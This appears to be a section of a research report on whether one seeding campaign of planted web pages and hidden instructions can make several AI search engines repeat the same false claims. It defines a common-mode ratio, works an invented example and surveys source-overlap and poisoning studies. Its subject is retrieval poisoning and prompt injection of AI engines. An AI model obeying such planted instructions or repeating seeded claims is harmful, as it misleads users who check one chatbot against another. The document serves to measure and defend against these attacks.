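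A fair comparison would test the same engine on three versions of a page: one with a visible recommendation, one with a hidden instruction and one with neither. The version with neither matters most when the model might do what the instruction requests anyway. A model that inserts random numbers into a summary is almost certainly following the hidden instruction, but a model that reviews a product favourably may be doing so only because the product is good.

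## Whether one campaign can move several providers at once

Someone who doubts a chatbot's answer can ask another company's chatbot the same question. This is a good check if the two make mistakes independently, but not if both have found the same planted page. Such a shared source produces a common-mode effect, an error that appears in several AI systems at once.

To measure the effect, let p₁, p₂ and so on be the rates at which each of n engines repeats a seeded claim. Then

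common-mode ratio = P(all n engines repeat the claim) ÷ (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)

If the engines' errors were independent, the chance that all of them would repeat the claim would be the product of their individual rates of repeating it. Divide the rate at which all of them actually repeat it by that product. A ratio of 1 fits independent errors, and a higher ratio means the engines tend to make this error together.

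In an invented example, three engines each repeat a false claim in 30 percent of their answers. If they err independently, all three repeat it 0.3³ = 2.7 percent of the time, and at least two do so 21.6 percent of the time. Suppose instead that a planted page reaches all three engines half the time and none of them otherwise, and that each engine that receives it independently repeats the claim with probability 0.6. Each engine's rate is still 30 percent, but all three now repeat the claim 0.5 × 0.6³ = 10.8 percent of the time, and at least two do so 32.4 percent of the time. The common-mode ratio is 10.8 / 2.7 = 4.

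A user who reads the false claim in one chatbot and checks it in a second has a 30 percent chance of seeing it repeated if the engines' errors are independent, and a 60 percent chance if the engines share the page. Asking a third doesn't solve the problem, because when two engines have repeated the claim from the shared page, the third will also do so 60 percent of the time.

The same figures can arise without a shared page. Suppose half of a campaign's claims are easy to plant, so that each engine repeats them 60 percent of the time, and the engines never repeat the other half. Even if the engines err independently on each claim, the pooled results are still 30, 10.8 and 32.4 percent. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026), a paper on why AI models agree so often, makes the general point that agreement is excessive only relative to some baseline, and that a different baseline can reverse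 the conclusion. Whether the cause is a shared page or easily planted claims matters more to a researcher than to a user, who can't tell which claims are the easy ones.

### What pulls engines together

Two engines that query the same search index can both find a planted page that ranks well there. Engines with different indexes may still favour the same popular sites. *User First Intelligence* describes an audit of five systems on 11,000 real queries, in which Wikipedia was the most-cited domain. A false edit to a Wikipedia article might therefore reach several of them. Developers also train models on overlapping crawls of the web, and Waight's team found signs of Chinese state media in models from both OpenAI and Anthropic.

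Models from different companies also tend to make the same mistakes when nobody has planted anything. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected from random picks among the wrong answers. Some agreement above 33 percent is unsurprising, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. But the more accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies, so checking one model's answer against another's may not become more useful as models improve.

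*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. It suggests overlapping training data as one cause, though an event that surprised everyone would also produce correlated errors. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting providers can overstate how many independent opinions a user gets, because their models can make the same mistakes. Neither study tested planted content, but models that make similar errors may also repeat the same planted claims.

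### Which indexes the engines use

Gemini uses Google Search and Copilot uses Bing. Press reports that OpenAI also relies largely on Bing are hard to confirm. Guerra and colleagues examined the search logs that ChatGPT's website sends to a user's browser and found some overlap with Google's results for the same queries, but they could not determine whether OpenAI used its own search system, another company's, or a mix. Researchers usually access Claude and Perplexity through each provider's own search tool, which doesn't reveal which index it uses.

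Even a shared index does not guarantee similar sources. Gemini and AI Overviews are both Google products, but in StratCom's Latvian study, Gemini cited hostile sources in Russian-language answers almost three times as often as AI Overviews did. Engines may send different queries to the same index, and some change their queries from one run to the next. In *Ask Again* (2026), a study of repeated questions, ChatGPT used the same search query in every run in only 2 of 400 sets of runs, while Perplexity did so in 298.

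The three open research agents that Zhang and colleagues tested all used the same Google-based search service and the same language model. The researchers listed the user-generated pages that recurred for each agent. Of the 54 pages on Co-STORM's list, 37 were also on STORM's, so a comment planted on one of those 37 would often have had a chance of reaching both agents. The shared pages made up 20 percent of the 181 on either list, but that figure looks small because STORM's list was three times as long as Co-STORM's. For the attack, however, Zhang and colleagues chose the best pages for each agent separately, and they did not measure how often the same planted text changed the reports of all three.

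Engines also differ in which sources they prefer and filter out. *Generative Engine Optimization* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a test with questions about well-known brands, in which social platforms supplied 23.8 percent of Perplexity's citations and none of ChatGPT's. A comment planted on YouTube or Reddit might therefore have influenced Perplexity but not ChatGPT. Claude's sudden drop in citations of two Russian state outlets suggests that providers can also change their filters independently.

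### How much the cited sources overlap

Chen and colleagues at the University of Toronto found in 2026 that four engines shared only 4 to 15 percent of their sites with Google's top ten. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) used Google's top 100 links instead. GPT models again overlapped with Google the least, while Gemini overlapped the most. But two engines that both differ from Google could still resemble each other.

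In their 2025 study, the Toronto researchers asked Claude, ChatGPT and Perplexity for product rankings and recommendations, then pooled the sites each engine cited on a subject and compared the lists. For cars, Claude and Perplexity had 25 percent of their combined sites in common, Claude and ChatGPT 15 percent, and ChatGPT and Perplexity 10 percent. For consumer electronics, the figures were 20, 15 and 9 percent. Because the lists cover many questions, two engines can share a site without citing it for the same question. The few sites that all three used were mainly large review publications, such as Consumer Reports and TechRadar, where outsiders can't simply add text.

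*Scoring With the Engine* (Tannenbaum, 2026) put 15 questions about AI visibility software to ChatGPT, Copilot, Google and Perplexity on one day in June 2026 and compared the citations in their answers. On average, two engines answering the same question shared 0.8 percent of their cited pages and 2.7 percent of their cited sites. In 85 percent of comparisons, they shared no pages. Of the 528 pages cited, 509 appeared on only one engine and the other 19 appeared on two. ChatGPT and Copilot, which may both use Bing, shared fewer pages than the average pair.

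Ordinary variation between runs doesn't explain this. When Tannenbaum compared an engine's citations with its own from a day earlier, 33 percent of the pages matched.

The 0.8 percent overlap between engines is well above chance, since engines that picked independently from the whole web would almost never share a page. Tannenbaum also reports that the overlap was far below a random baseline, but this doesn't mean the engines avoid each other's sources. The baseline assumes that each engine picks only from pages that at least one of the four cited for that question. Even if the four engines cited ten pages each, all different, the baseline would predict that any two of them share 2.5 pages on average.

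The study is also small, covers a single subject, and comes from the founder of a company that sells software for improving visibility in AI search. But larger audits have found similar results. Tannenbaum cites one by Grossman and others that used 11,500 queries to compare Google's ordinary results, AI Overviews and Gemini. The average overlap was below 20 percent, even though Google runs all three.

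AI search sources can differ as much between languages as between companies. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) found that the two companies' services shared 3.2 percent of their sites when both answered in Chinese, while Google's Chinese and English answers shared 3.4 percent. In their 2025 study, the Toronto researchers found that ChatGPT cited almost entirely different sites in each language, while Claude cited many of the same sites across languages, most of them in English. An English-language campaign might therefore reach Claude users in other languages more easily than ChatGPT users.

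Engines' sources overlap slightly more on obscure subjects. When the Toronto researchers asked about less familiar brands in their 2026 study, the overlap rose by about one percentage point, probably because there were fewer relevant sites to choose from. The overlap could be much larger in data voids, because if only one page exists on a subject, every engine that finds anything will find that page.

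### Similar answers from different sources

Engines that share few sources can still give the same answers. In the Toronto researchers' 2025 study, pairs of engines asked to name a brand gave the same name 76 to 81 percent of the time for well-known brands and 71 to 76 percent for niche ones. Training may have led the models to favour the same brands, or different sites may have recommended the same products.

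A campaign can produce the second kind of agreement by putting copies of an article on many sites. Tannenbaum counts copies at different addresses as different pages, so four engines that all retrieved the same planted article could still have zero overlap. Overlap between claims matters more for seeding than overlap between pages, but none of these audits measured it.

### Results from several providers

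The table lists the main results that cover more than one provider, including some from studies described earlier. The last column shows whether a study compared engines on the same question or page, a comparison needed to measure any effect the engines share.

| Study | Engines | What it measured | Spread between engines | Joint results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guerra and colleagues | ChatGPT, Gemini, Sonar Pro | Answers showing a planted page | 30–33% | Partly, by page |
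| Liu and colleagues | Ten engines | Whether an engine cited planted articles on an invented concept within a week | 8 of 10 did | Yes, over a week |
| Alyukov and colleagues | ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Grok | Answers citing the Pravda network | 0–27% | Yes, by question |
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | Ten chatbots | Answers repeating the network's false claims | Withheld (average 33%) | For a few claims |
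| StratCom, Latvia | Gemini, Claude, AI Overviews, OpenAI search | Russian-language answers citing hostile sources | 17–58% | No |
| Global Disinformation Index | Claude, Mistral | Answers presenting a contested or false claim as true | 20–34% | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | Gemini and OpenAI research agents | Citations of user-generated pages | 0.4–12% | No |
| Waight and colleagues | Two OpenAI and two Anthropic models | Comparisons in which the Chinese answer was more favourable to China than the English one | 69–88% | No |
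| Chen and colleagues (2025) | Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity | How often two engines named the same brand | 71–81% | Yes, in pairs |
| Tannenbaum | ChatGPT, Copilot, Google, Perplexity | Cited pages that two engines had in common | 0–1.7% | Yes, in pairs |

Similar averages can hide very different behaviour. The three engines in the first row look almost interchangeable, although they favoured pages on different sites.

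Guerra and colleagues do not report how often all three engines showed the same page, but their results for individual pages allow a partial check. Each page had nine chances to appear, three on each engine. A page that appeared at least seven times must have appeared on all three engines, because two engines can account for at most six appearances. Nine of the 56 pages appeared that often. A rough calculation from each engine's success rate on each kind of site suggests that about three would have if the engines were independent. The engines therefore tended to show the same pages, though this may be because some claims were easier to plant on every engine.

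The most direct evidence that a single campaign can reach many providers is the experiment by Liu and colleagues, in which eight of ten engines cited articles on an invented concept. Once an engine began citing the articles, it did so in about 63 percent of its answers on the subject, so two such engines would both cite them about 40 percent of the time even if they behaved independently. But the articles had no competition, because nobody else had written about the concept.

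The Pravda network did much worse in the test by Alyukov and colleagues. On each of the five questions that produced any citations of the network, only one of the four chatbots cited it. NewsGuard, by contrast, asked ten chatbots a question that falsely assumed Zelensky had banned Truth Social, and six accepted the premise. But the question's wording could have misled all six even if nobody had seeded the claim.

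### From "all engines are vulnerable" to "one campaign moves them all"

Even if every engine repeats some planted claims, one campaign may not be able to change all their answers. If all we know is that three engines each repeat 30 percent of a set of claims, the share that all three repeat could be anywhere from 0 percent, if they have no claim in common, to 30 percent, if they all repeat the same ones.

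A single campaign can also reach engines that use different sources, by using different pages for different engines. Tang and colleagues mapped a Chinese promotional network that posted on many platforms. Eight of the nine assistants tested cited at least one page that matched the network's articles.

A campaign can move several engines at once without a common-mode effect if it succeeds often enough on each one. If more pages raised each engine's rate in the invented example from 30 to 60 percent, all three would repeat the claim together 21.6 percent of the time even if their errors were fully independent, twice as often as with the shared page.

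To measure how much a real campaign moves several engines together, researchers would need to ask the engines the same questions at about the same time, cover both seeded and similar unseeded claims, and report the answers question by question. Much of this work is already done for planted test pages. Guerra and colleagues collected all 504 of their answers on one day, so a breakdown by page and engine would be enough to calculate how often the three engines showed the same page.
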